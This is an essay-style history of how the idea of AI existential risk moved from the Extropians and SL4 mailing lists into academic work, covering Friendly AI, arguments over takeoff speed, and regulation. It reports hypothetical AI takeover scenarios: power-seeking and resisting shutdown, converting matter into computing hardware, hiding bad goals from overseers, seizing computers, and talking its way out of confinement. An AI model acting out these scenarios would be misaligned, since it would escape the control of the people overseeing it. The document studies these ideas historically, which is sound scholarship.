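# How AI existential risk moved from internet mailing lists into academia

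## The idea, the main institutions and the question of framing

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems far more capable than people will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. In the 1990s, most of the sustained argument about it took place on a few email lists used by transhumanists, who want to use technology to go far beyond present human biology and lifespan. Within twenty-five years, institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were studying the risk, rich charitable funders were supporting the work, and the idea had entered government advice. The research field of AI safety grew partly out of the idea, though people still dispute the field's boundaries. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warned scholars of international relations in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between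 the United States and China could end with both countries losing control to AI systems.

Academics who took up the idea of AI existential risk may also have adopted habits of thought from the mailing lists. How much of the way they now describe the danger came from the lists, and how much from elsewhere?

### Superintelligence, existential risk and the basic argument

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom gave superintelligence its usual definition. His 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", however it is built. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. Rendall and colleagues use the term for AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

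Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second half of that definition, humanity can suffer an existential catastrophe that kills nobody. For example, Bostrom's catalogue of disasters includes "crunches", in which people live on but never develop into posthumanity. Counting this as a loss reflects a transhumanist view, and not everyone kept it. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* points out that the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge used a plainer definition, a threat to the existence of the whole species.

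The basic argument for concern is a short chain:

1. People will probably build AI systems much more capable than themselves, and those systems will pursue goals.
2. Intelligence does not bring good goals with it. A system can plan brilliantly in the service of something worthless. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. A system with the wrong goal therefore has reason to gather power and resist shutdown, a tendency Bostrom calls instrumental convergence.
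4. People could not retake control from something much cleverer than they are, so a mistake about its goals would be final.
5. Unless the builders get the goals right beforehand, then, building such a system leads to existential catastrophe.

In Bostrom's 2002 illustration, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. The superintelligence need not hate anyone to do this. The Singularity Institute, the first organisation to work on the problem full time, gave its own explanation under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". It said that people need scarce resources to survive, and an AI may have other uses for those resources.

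Critics have disputed each link in the argument. One of the better objections comes from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, retells it using the example of aeroplanes. Most possible aeroplane designs leave at least one window open, yet engineers reliably build planes with the windows shut. Likewise, a claim about most possible goals is weak evidence about the goals that engineers will actually produce. Burden grants the point but doubts that it removes the danger, since a system might learn to hide bad goals before anyone could correct them.

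*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at roughly 5%. Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, split the argument for the risk into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. A year later, Carlsmith's estimate was above 10%. These are one person's judgements, and Carlsmith calls them "highly-unstable", but the separate premises help readers who reject the estimate identify which probabilities they dispute.

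### The scientists who came first

The core worry predates the mailing lists. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) noted that a checkers program could outplay its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and concluded that people may understand a fast machine's actions only when it is too late to stop them. Wiener wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". His example was a bottle factory that maximises output and bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles.

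In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and called the resulting runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion". Good was hopeful, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But in 1959 Good had written that such an explosion might lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and in 1970 Good proposed an association to study the matter. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lukeprog (2012) includes both passages in a timeline of early ideas.

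In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) said he expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and named human extinction as one possible result. He argued that locking the machine up would fail, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its captors will talk its way out. The talk came after the Extropians list opened in 1991, but Vinge may still count as a forerunner, since his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* traces the idea's first appearance in print to a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*.

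### From the Extropians list to December 2026

Most of the dates up to 2023 follow *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology.

- 1991: The Extropians, a branch of the transhumanist movement, open their email list.
- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity outside any university, to build a "Friendly" AI, one that acts for human benefit.
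- Early 2000s: Yudkowsky and others discuss superintelligence on a second list, SL4. The investor Peter Thiel and, later, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn become the main early donors.
- 2005: Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford.
- 2006: The economist Robin Hanson starts the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky's posts provide the seed of the forum LessWrong.
- 2012: Cambridge academics and Tallinn found CSER, which the chronology lists under 2013.
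- 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its subject gains ground in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: Elon Musk gives $10 million for AI safety research, and helps to found OpenAI.
- 2016: Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area, and goes on to become the field's largest funder.
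- 2018: The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opens at Oxford. Much of its work concerns longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.
- 2022: The cryptocurrency exchange FTX starts a large fund for such work and collapses in November. OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2023: Britain holds the first AI Safety Summit, and the British and American governments set up AI safety institutes.
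- 2024: FHI closes.
- 2025: GPI closes. Open Philanthropy renames itself Coefficient Giving.
- 2026: Academics are still extending the argument and still attacking it. Rendall and colleagues take it to international relations in October; in November *Whose Safety?* (2026) ties the field's roots to eugenics.

The chronology labels 2013 to 2022 a time of "separation from transhumanism". That is right as a description of names and brands, since MIRI sold the word "Singularity" to another organisation. It is harder to say whether the ideas separated too, and that depends on which ideas one means.

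### Five features of the framing

Framing here means the choice of what the danger is, whom it threatens, how it arrives and who should deal with it. Someone just as frightened of powerful AI as the people on the mailing lists and in the institutes could frame it differently. They might fear that a handful of companies will use obedient machines to entrench themselves over several decades, and look to courts and voters for the remedy. The framing that came out of the lists and institutes has five features.

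1. The danger is a goal-directed agent. Carlsmith's comparison is with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. A power-seeking AI would be trying. A rival picture, which Burden credits to the engineer Eric Drexler, has many separate AI services, each doing a bounded task.
2. The stakes are extinction and the loss of all the lives that might have followed. In a passage that the Alignment Forum's entry on *Existential risk* quotes, Bostrom reckons that for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years. A decade later, in the journal *Global Policy*, Bostrom argued that on many theories of value even small reductions in the risk have enormous expected value.
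3. The change is sudden. Vinge wrote of all the old rules going "perhaps in the blink of an eye".
4. The remedy is technical work, which a small group of experts does in advance. The case for doing it in advance rests on Bostrom's point in 2002 that nobody can manage existential risks by trial and error, because the first error leaves no one to learn from it.
5. The problem is separate from the harms that AI does now, such as discrimination or surveillance. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats safety and ethics as two research silos. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes them as camps, often opposed, despite some shared concerns.

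A person can accept some of these ideas and reject others. Carlsmith's argument involves an AI agent but does not depend on a sudden jump in capability. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that people often define the whole field by catastrophic future harms, and argues against doing so.

The forerunners did not hold all five either. Wiener described the agent with the wrong purpose, and Good and Vinge described the sudden runaway. But Wiener treated dangerous machines as one of the social consequences of automation, and Vinge listed job losses among the early symptoms of the Singularity, so neither separated the problem from present concerns. None of the three multiplied the danger by the number of people who might otherwise live. If the mailing lists added something of their own, it was probably that calculation or the choice of remedy.

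In August 1998 Bostrom posted a definition of superintelligence to the Extropians list and asked who should work on making it safe. *FAQ* (Bostrom 1998) lists not only AI researchers but also economists, sociologists, science-fiction writers, military strategists, politicians and legislators. If a small technical group later took charge of the problem, that narrowing was not simply inherited from the mailing list and needs its own explanation.

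### Four rival explanations

The simplest explanation is that people brought the framing with them from the lists. According to lukeprog, the Extropians list was home to many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a hostile version of this argument. As *Whose Safety?* summarises their case, AI safety descends from an overlapping bundle of ideologies that includes transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism, and through them from the eugenics tradition. If the framing came from the lists, its features should appear there before they appear in papers, preferably in the words of the same people. Similarity alone would not show that it did, because a list subscriber and a professor could each have got the same ideas from reading I. J. Good.

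Donors' preferences are the second possible explanation. Funding one kind of question produces more work on it, and researchers who want jobs notice what gets funded. *Whose Safety?* draws on work by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who describe AI safety as a community with shared commitments and overlapping funding networks. Testing this explanation means checking whether the work changed after the funding arrived, and whether people without the funding framed the issue differently. *Measuring the Machine* counts financial interests among the causes of the split between safety and ethics, but calls it simplistic to treat them as the only cause.

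Academic publishing may also have helped shape how the risk was framed, since referees like definitions, formal models and arguments they can check. Burden describes a turn in the 2000s from speculative futurism to decision theory and Bayesian reasoning, when AI researchers generally were modelling their systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. On this account, the idea of AI as a goal-directed agent came at least as much from the standard textbook as from the mailing lists.

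The last possible explanation is the progress of AI itself. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, took off in 2012. Burden describes how safety research then became more empirical while researchers questioned the older premises, including the sudden jump. On this view, mainstream concern would have grown even if the Extropians had never met. The best evidence for it would be researchers who had no link to the mailing lists or the donors but reached the same framing after looking at the same systems.

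More than one explanation could be correct. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety's intellectual roots to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and also says the field took formal shape in the mid-2010s as AI came into practical use. Deep learning's breakthrough, Bostrom's book and the first very large donations all came between 2012 and 2016, so the timing of a shift in framing around 2015 fits several explanations about equally well.

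### What the records can and cannot show

Publications have firm dates, but their footnotes show only the influences that authors chose to acknowledge, and a philosopher trying to publish in a journal had little reason to cite an email. The people who write institutes' reports and memoirs have reputations to protect. Grant records list sums and recipients but not the conversations that came before. Surveys and citation counts measure attention better than agreement, and government documents seldom show who persuaded the officials.

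According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues did an ethnographic study of the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and found a close-knit group with outsized influence on policy. But the field already had money and institutions when they studied it, so they can only infer how it began.

Many of the histories come from insiders. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote as "lukeprog", ran the Singularity Institute when the 2012 timeline appeared. *History of AI Risk Thought*, by pedrochaves, tells much the same story, from Butler and Good through Vinge to the Extropians, but it is based on Muehlhauser's work, so their agreement adds little evidence that the story is accurate.

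The mailing list archives are the sources closest to the beginning, but the public archive of the Extropians list is missing roughly the first five years, from 1991. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. Muehlhauser gave 1998 as the first public year, then conceded the error when Wei Dai, a reader, replied that the archive also held messages from 1996 and 1997.

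## What the mailing list archives show

### What survives

The early years of the Extropians list may be permanently lost. In June 1999 a subscriber, Harvey Newstrom, explained that the list had begun as a service for paying members and that nobody had archived the early messages. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria and called the messages material for "the SCHOOLBOOKS of the future". Some subscribers may still have private copies.

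Much more survives from 1996 onwards. Wei Dai, who corrected Muehlhauser's dates, took part in the original list and hosts an index of its messages, which covers about 130,000 by some 2,000 authors. The list later restarted on a new platform after technical trouble, and the new archive begins about a year and a half after the old one ends. The post *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* introduces a site that combines the two archives, with some 256,000 messages over 20 years. Visitors can read everything one person wrote, follow a thread in order, filter by keyword, or browse messages that software has grouped by similarity.

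The site makes it much easier to check whether an idea appeared on the list before it appeared in a paper. But the keyword tags match words rather than ideas. In 2000, people who wanted the state to control AI research talked about "Turing Police", after the agency in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, so a search for "AI governance" would miss them.

The site does not cover SL4. Wei Dai hosts a separate mirror of that list, dated July 2013. Its messages go back at least to the spring of 2000, when SL4 ran on the commercial service eGroups, as the advertisements at the foot of *Re: [SL4] washington post article* show. Other messages survive because participants kept them on their own websites. These records are less neutral, since each participant chose what to keep.

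### Who took part

Wikipedia's list of notable Extropians subscribers has eleven names, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, and Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky was an eminent professor before the mailing list existed. Bostrom and Hanson got their permanent university posts later, at Oxford and George Mason University respectively, and Yudkowsky never held one. At least four people from the mailing list went on to positions at FHI in Oxford: Bostrom, Drexler, Hanson (as a research associate), and Anders Sandberg, whom Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) counts among the mailing list's most influential participants in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

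This is good evidence that people carried ideas from the mailing list into a university, but weaker evidence about the list as a whole, because anyone naming its notable members picks the few who became famous. The archive also contains a 1996 email by Bostrom that caused a scandal in 2023.

Max More recalls in a piece on Roots of Progress that he and another graduate student, both "with no money", created the Extropy Institute, which ran the list. He adds that this was before Silicon Valley gave millions to organisations that grew out of the movement. Donors can hardly have shaped what people wrote on the list in the early 1990s. Their lack of influence is less clear from 2000, since Yudkowsky by then signed his messages as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute.

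### Friendly AI and the speed of change

In September 2000, Extropians subscribers discussed why an AI would want to be friendly. One of them did not understand what a "slow" singularity could be. Lorrey (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, explained on 28 September that a fast singularity is one in which growth runs away within days, weeks or months of the first machine smarter than people. In the same thread, a subscriber signing as samantha wanted to plan for the slower case, because people might then be able to steer for longer, which could decide whether billions lived or died.

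Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher at the company Webmind, leaned towards the slower case. On 1 October he told SL4 that he had no "big" concerns about an AI becoming evil by itself, since it would grow up serving people rather than among predators and prey. He worried more about evil humans using AI. The next day, Atkins (2000) forwarded the message and an extract from Goertzel's forthcoming book to the Extropians list in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*. The extract describes a society of "Webminds" that trade answers and keep selfish members in line by refusing to deal with them. Goertzel considered a global authority that would let only compassionate programs onto the internet, but dismissed the idea because nobody owns the internet.

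In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, posted on 24 October, Yudkowsky (2000) described his disagreement with Goertzel. He wrote that Goertzel seemed to expect an AI that grew more intelligent slowly and went on working inside a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped either to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or to get him to agree that "it makes sense to overdesign for that scenario". The second aim is clever because it doesn't require agreement on the facts. If safeguards built for the fast case also work in the slow one, anybody who is unsure should build for the fast case. However, a planner who assumes there will be no time leaves out safeguards that need it, such as inspections, lawsuits and learning from small failures.

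In the same message, Yudkowsky reported that Minsky, after hearing him speak, had said something to the effect that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach Conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to stop people interfering. Yudkowsky thought this was elementary and had "written him off". Eight months later Yudkowsky used a similar example, in which an AI working on the Riemann Hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware, and Bostrom's version followed in 2002. So an AI professor was using this now-standard example before either Yudkowsky or Bostrom put it in a formal paper. But Minsky was also on the Extropians list, so this doesn't show that the idea had a purely academic origin.

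Yudkowsky showed Goertzel part of his work on Friendly AI that winter. In a message of 28 January, collected in his archive *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* (Goertzel, 2001), Goertzel accepted that machines without evolved aggression or jealousy would probably be "vastly mentally healthier than humans". But he doubted that they would stay friendly, for two reasons. AIs might come to find other AIs more interesting than people, as most people find other people more interesting than animals. And because computing resources are finite and programs can copy themselves, the AIs with the most drive would tend to survive.

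Yudkowsky replied that evolution needs both copying and copying errors. He asked why a Friendly AI would copy itself if it could foresee that this would lead to cutthroat competition, and why it would let its copies' goals change. Goertzel answered that a cautious AI would test an improvement on a modified clone before changing itself, which is copying with variation. He thought the first AIs able to reproduce without help would probably take care to keep their offspring friendly, but he doubted that this would still hold in the "99'th generation", when friendliness to humans might be number 5,347 on the list of priorities.

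On 18 April 2001 Yudkowsky sent the Extropians list a draft for comment, in a message titled *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* The draft was 740 kilobytes, more than twice as long as the rest of the paper it belonged to. In the table of contents, the policy section marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus.

The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, came out on 15 June. In it, Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI to cover any system advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. A design had to keep working however intelligent the system became, so it could not rely on the AI being limited or holding false beliefs. He also called it "conservative" to assume that nobody could constrain an AI by force. As far as the design was concerned, this ended much of the dispute with Goertzel, because the specification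 now covered the fast case.

Goertzel objected again on 8 March 2002 in *Novamente goal system*, an SL4 post containing a draft book section about his own AI design. He argued that an AI modifying itself to stay friendly could make a small mistake that left it slightly worse at judging what friendliness is. It would then use that faulty judgement to guide its next modification, and the errors could build up. Telling the AI never to change its concept of friendliness would not obviously help, because the concept's meaning depends on its links to everything else in the system, and those change too. As Goertzel understood it, Yudkowsky expected an AI capable of sophisticated self-modification to make too few mistakes for this to happen. Goertzel pointed out that the AI might become that reliable only after its idea of friendliness had drifted. His tentative remedy was constant contact with friendly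 humans.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky also differed over how bad the result would be. In a message of 24 January 2001, Goertzel wrote that the things he valued most in humanity, such as intelligence and compassion, could continue in other forms of life, and that he didn't "see human-ness itself as a virtue". Someone with that view can expect AIs to become indifferent to people yet find the prospect much less frightening.

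Subscribers also argued about whether a superintelligence could be confined. Vinge had said in 1993 that it would talk its way out of any prison, and some subscribers did not believe him. In March and July 2002, Yudkowsky ran two role-plays over text chat in which he took the part of the AI (the March date comes from his own website). He announced them to the Extropians list on 6 July, in *AI-Box Experiments*. Both times the other player let the AI out. Yudkowsky refused a subscriber's request to read the conversations, and the transcripts stayed secret, so nobody else can judge whether the arguments that persuaded the two players would persuade anyone in a real laboratory.

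### The case for regulation

Some subscribers wanted the state involved well before 2003. On 2 October 2000, Atkins told fellow subscriber Eugene Leitl that there were no Turing Police and that none seemed to be on the way. "Perhaps there should be one", Leitl replied. Leitl had argued himself into favouring a temporary halt to AI research, which he said he would once never have dreamt of doing, and he asked Atkins and Yudkowsky to reconsider whether they would really get the machine they meant to build. But he did not want to campaign for controls, saying that he was no good at politics and did not expect the threat to matter for two or three decades. In *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, a subscriber who signed as J. R. found it plausible that society would restrict AI research, but expected people to settle the matter "with their check books".

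The fullest case came from Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), posted to SL4 and a list on artificial general intelligence on 9 May 2003, raised four objections. The main one was political. The Singularity Institute expected any rules enforced by Congress to be "completely unworkable", and it trusted that the most advanced projects would have the best researchers, who would be most able to make AI friendly.

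Hibbard answered that companies and governments, not researchers, would make the choice. The most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, so companies and governments would own them and train them to seek profit or military power. He argued that only a strong public movement, with a government agency to monitor projects and enforce rules, could make the owners build machines that protected everyone's interests. He compared such regulation to the rules on cars, household chemicals and pollution.

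Hibbard's other objections were about design. He complained that the Institute had not strictly defined words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", so a rich organisation could define them to suit itself. He also argued that a machine could work out what the Institute meant by friendliness only once it understood most human minds in depth, and that until then it would have to learn from whatever values its programmers gave it. He thought the Institute relied too much on Bayesian reasoning (updating probabilities as evidence comes in) and neglected learning from experience and reward.

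Yudkowsky replied on 10 May, under the heading *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, and Hibbard answered a day later. On 23 May Goertzel suggested that the argument was really about how fast AI would develop. People who expected a "soft takeoff", with AI arriving gradually, could reasonably talk about regulation and careful peer review. Those measures would help much less in a "hard takeoff", in which one system with a radically new design improved itself very quickly. Goertzel guessed that there would be a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find reassuring.

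Hibbard agreed on 26 May that timing mattered. He thought real machine intelligence was decades away because AI researchers had made no progress on connecting words to experience. In his view, a machine cannot reason well about horses if it doesn't link the word "horse" to any sights, sounds or smells. He expected years or decades more to pass between the first intelligent machines and a singularity. He thought the machines would start to surprise people during that time, voters would be frightened, and politicians would act. He did not want rules straight away because he thought they would do more harm than good at that stage of research.

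Hibbard then answered objections. To the concern that officials might not understand the designs, he replied that the government had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and that designers would have to show their work was safe. To the concern that outlaw projects might win the race, he replied that they would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government project could have a far larger budget. He had less to offer on countries that refused to regulate. He called this "a disturbing problem" and hoped that democracies would keep spreading and win the race. But he put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, so he preferred even a poor system of rules to none.

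On the same day, Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific rule, detailed enough for a government to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. He said no previous supporter had been able to do so. Hibbard replied on 29 May that his case rested on the danger of having no regulation, not on having all the answers about how to regulate. He also wrote a draft regulation at the Institute's request.

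Yudkowsky then attacked Hibbard's proposal that AIs should pursue human happiness, as recognised by the AIs in faces, voices and body language. He wrote on 29 May that such an AI could satisfy its goal with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and would seem to work properly until it was strong enough to replace people with them. Hibbard answered the next day that the essence of intelligence is a model of the world that predicts long-term effects. Such a model helps only if the AI uses it to predict real happiness rather than its outward signs.

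Yudkowsky had found a serious flaw in one proposed goal, and it did not depend on how fast AI improved. But pointing it out did not answer Hibbard's question about who would own the machines and choose their goals. In three weeks the discussion had moved from politics to engineering, where the Institute was most comfortable. In notes on his own website, Hibbard accused the Institute of contempt for the democratic process and compared its members to the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s.

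### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

A few years earlier, Yudkowsky feared that superintelligence would come too late. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set a target of creating it by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He thought nanotechnology was most likely to wipe out the human race, and that an AI smarter than people could prevent this if it arrived first. The plan was to develop the core of the AI as open-source software and build an industry around it. It called for supporters to oppose attempts to regulate AI, and to evade the rules if they passed. If necessary, the project could move to Australia or China.

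Yudkowsky was therefore already focused on extinction, and he saw AI as the way to prevent it. The documents suggest that his views then changed gradually. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he added a note that replaced the open-source project with a private research team but kept the old strategy as a fallback. He last edited the page on 25 April 2001, a week after circulating the Friendly AI draft. In June he wrote that success and failure could both have "arbitrarily large" consequences. At this stage he still wanted to build the AI, and Friendly AI was the engineering meant to make it safe.

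Yudkowsky's fear was vivid by May 2003, when he was writing about mannequins and "a nice, invisible, silent kill", but he still rejected regulation. He eventually changed his mind about that too. In January 2026 he debated More, Sandberg and another former list member, Natasha Vita-More, online. According to Mindplex, he now regards Friendly AI as a failed project and believes that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it.

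His stated reason in 2026 is that nobody can inspect today's language models well enough to know why they do what they do. He could not have learnt that from the mailing lists. The lists may explain why he was worried about AI at all, but what he now wants done about it is at least partly a response to technology that companies built later. Sandberg, More and Vita-More came from the same list and still disagree with him. Mindplex reports that the other participants stressed the danger of not building advanced AI, and More gave the example of deaths from ageing that it might prevent.

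### Which parts of the framing were in place by 2003

Few people in these exchanges disputed that any danger would come from a system with goals. Yudkowsky built this assumption into the definition of Friendly AI. Hibbard wanted to regulate the values an AI learned to pursue. Goertzel imagined many AIs instead of one, but each of his Webminds had goals and sought its own happiness.

People on the lists also discussed extinction, but they had only partly worked out the arithmetic that Bostrom later made famous. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that the consequences grow the farther one looks into the future, but he did not count the people who might live then or compare the total with other good causes. The main challenge to treating human extinction as the worst outcome was Goertzel's view that human-like values could survive without humans.

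The argument over sudden change was never settled, but it strongly influenced what people thought should be done. If an AI could go from human level to vastly superhuman in a few weeks, only its designers could help, and they would have to do their work beforehand. If the change took decades, voters, courts and inspectors would have time to act. Someone who joined SL4 in 2003 and accepted the Institute's view of speed would therefore have found its technical remedy much more natural, even without sharing its low opinion of Congress. According to Hibbard, most SL4 members opposed regulation.

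Nobody seems to have argued for keeping the problem separate from the ordinary harms of AI. The separation may have begun by accident, because there were fewer such harms to discuss in 2003. Hibbard came closest to joining the two, because he worried mainly about corporate and government power and took his models from everyday safety law. If his approach had won, it would have been harder to treat safety and ethics as different subjects later.

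The case for regulating AI did not prevail on the mailing lists. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) was still protesting on 10 May that a conference on the singularity had no speaker in favour of regulation. He suggested inviting James Hughes, and said that effective rules would need a public movement like those for the environment and consumer safety. A month later, Hibbard replied on SL4 to drafts of two chapters that Yudkowsky had written for an academic book.

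### From the lists to the blogs

In November 2006 Hanson began the blog *Overcoming Bias* with FHI, and Yudkowsky became one of its main writers. The blog published an economics professor, people from an Oxford institute and a charity researcher with no degree in one place, and people could read and comment without joining a mailing list. From 2009 its offshoot, the forum LessWrong, let readers write their own posts and vote on other people's. By 2011 LessWrong was roughly a thousand times as active as SL4, and a subscriber was proposing to close the old list.

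The best-known argument on *Overcoming Bias* had begun on the Extropians list ten years earlier. In September 1998, Hanson doubted that a few big insights would produce a superhuman AI. If half a dozen ideas were enough, he wrote, someone could put them on one page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good at programming AI as the experts. He argued that such skill instead took years of reading and experience. He cited Douglas Lenat, whose program EURISKO had improved its own rules of thumb. Lenat had concluded that most of the big ideas had been found and that progress now meant collecting huge numbers of small facts.

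Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, replied on 10 September that Lenat was wrong and that Lenat's fact-collecting project, Cyc, had failed to meet its main goals. He argued that big insights mattered as much as experience, giving the example of general relativity, whose central idea fits into two sentences even if it takes years to understand. He also argued that a machine that redesigned itself would be unlike anything in history, because the humans whom evolution had made smarter had not sped up evolution in turn.

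Yudkowsky wrote the difference as an equation, y′ = P(y), meaning that the rate of an AI's progress depends on how intelligent the AI already is. Whether that progress is sudden depends on the shape of P, which nobody knew. If P(y) is proportional to y, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If it is proportional to y², intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so that P(y) is proportional to the square root of y, intelligence eventually grows only as the square of the time elapsed. Yudkowsky said he would bet all his possessions that a real AI would not follow the equation.

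Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question in late 2008, in posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for very fast self-improvement. On 12 November Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Hanson wrote that tools do help to improve other tools, but that such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

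Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. This was about as good a start as UberTool could have. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, more than one team can supply. He also listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead. Information leaks make such a lead less likely because rivals can copy the leader. Hanson thought this was why farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier breakthroughs such as the origin of life.

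Yudkowsky accepted most of the list but thought the comparison with farming set "too low a standard". He compared AI to the arrival of human brains instead. He cared about "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output goes back into improving the competitor. Engelbart's tools helped his staff, but the staff went on thinking with the same brains, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be changing the thing that did the designing. It might also seize badly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against its rivals, so one AI's gain would be another's loss.

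Hanson had the better historical evidence, because every case he used had happened. But no case in history involved a mind that could rewrite itself, so his evidence could not rule out what Yudkowsky described. The two debated in person in 2011 and still disagreed. MIRI, Yudkowsky's employer, published the collected debate in 2013, including Hanson's side. The slow view lost influence, although it had not been refuted. Hanson, a professor with a connection to FHI, remained a capable defender of it, but the forum that grew out of the blog had formed around Yudkowsky's writing, and new readers usually encountered Yudkowsky's side first.

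The archives help establish who made an argument and when. It is harder to tell whether the argument persuaded anyone, since most readers of a mailing list never write to it and people rarely announce that they have changed their minds. Public praise can mislead too. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with endorsements from Drexler, who later developed the rival picture of many separate AI services, and from Goertzel, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Goertzel later rejected the Institute's central claim in an essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He accepted that advanced AI might be an existential risk, but said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear logical argument for the Institute's stronger view.

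## How list arguments became papers and books

The Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI* itself, after list subscribers had commented on a draft. Over the next fifteen years, the argument reached academic readers largely through five publications: an article by Bostrom (2002), two chapters by Yudkowsky (2008), a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).

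### A journal with transhumanist origins

"Existential Risks" began as a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. In a notice on the institute's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom offered a longer written version, asked for comments and wondered if it might become a white paper for the institute. It came out instead in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002. Bostrom gave Yale's philosophy department as his address on the title page, and Oxford's research archive lists the article as peer reviewed.

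Bostrom and David Pearce had founded the journal in 1998 as *The Journal of Transhumanism*, according to the *Journal History* of what is now the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The journal welcomes subjects that many mainstream journals "shun as too speculative, radical, or interdisciplinary". An editorial, *Celebrating our past, imagining our future*, lists Bostrom, Hanson and James Hughes among the journal's first four editors.

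In a bibliography, Bostrom's article looks like a Yale philosopher's paper in a refereed journal, but he was also a transhumanist who had helped to found that journal. The refereeing may still have been careful. Bostrom thanked several anonymous referees, as well as Hanson, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute and John Leslie, a philosopher who had written a book on human extinction. But referees for this journal were unlikely to ask whether failing to become posthuman is really a catastrophe. Bostrom sorted existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and he defined all but the first by what happens to posthumanity.

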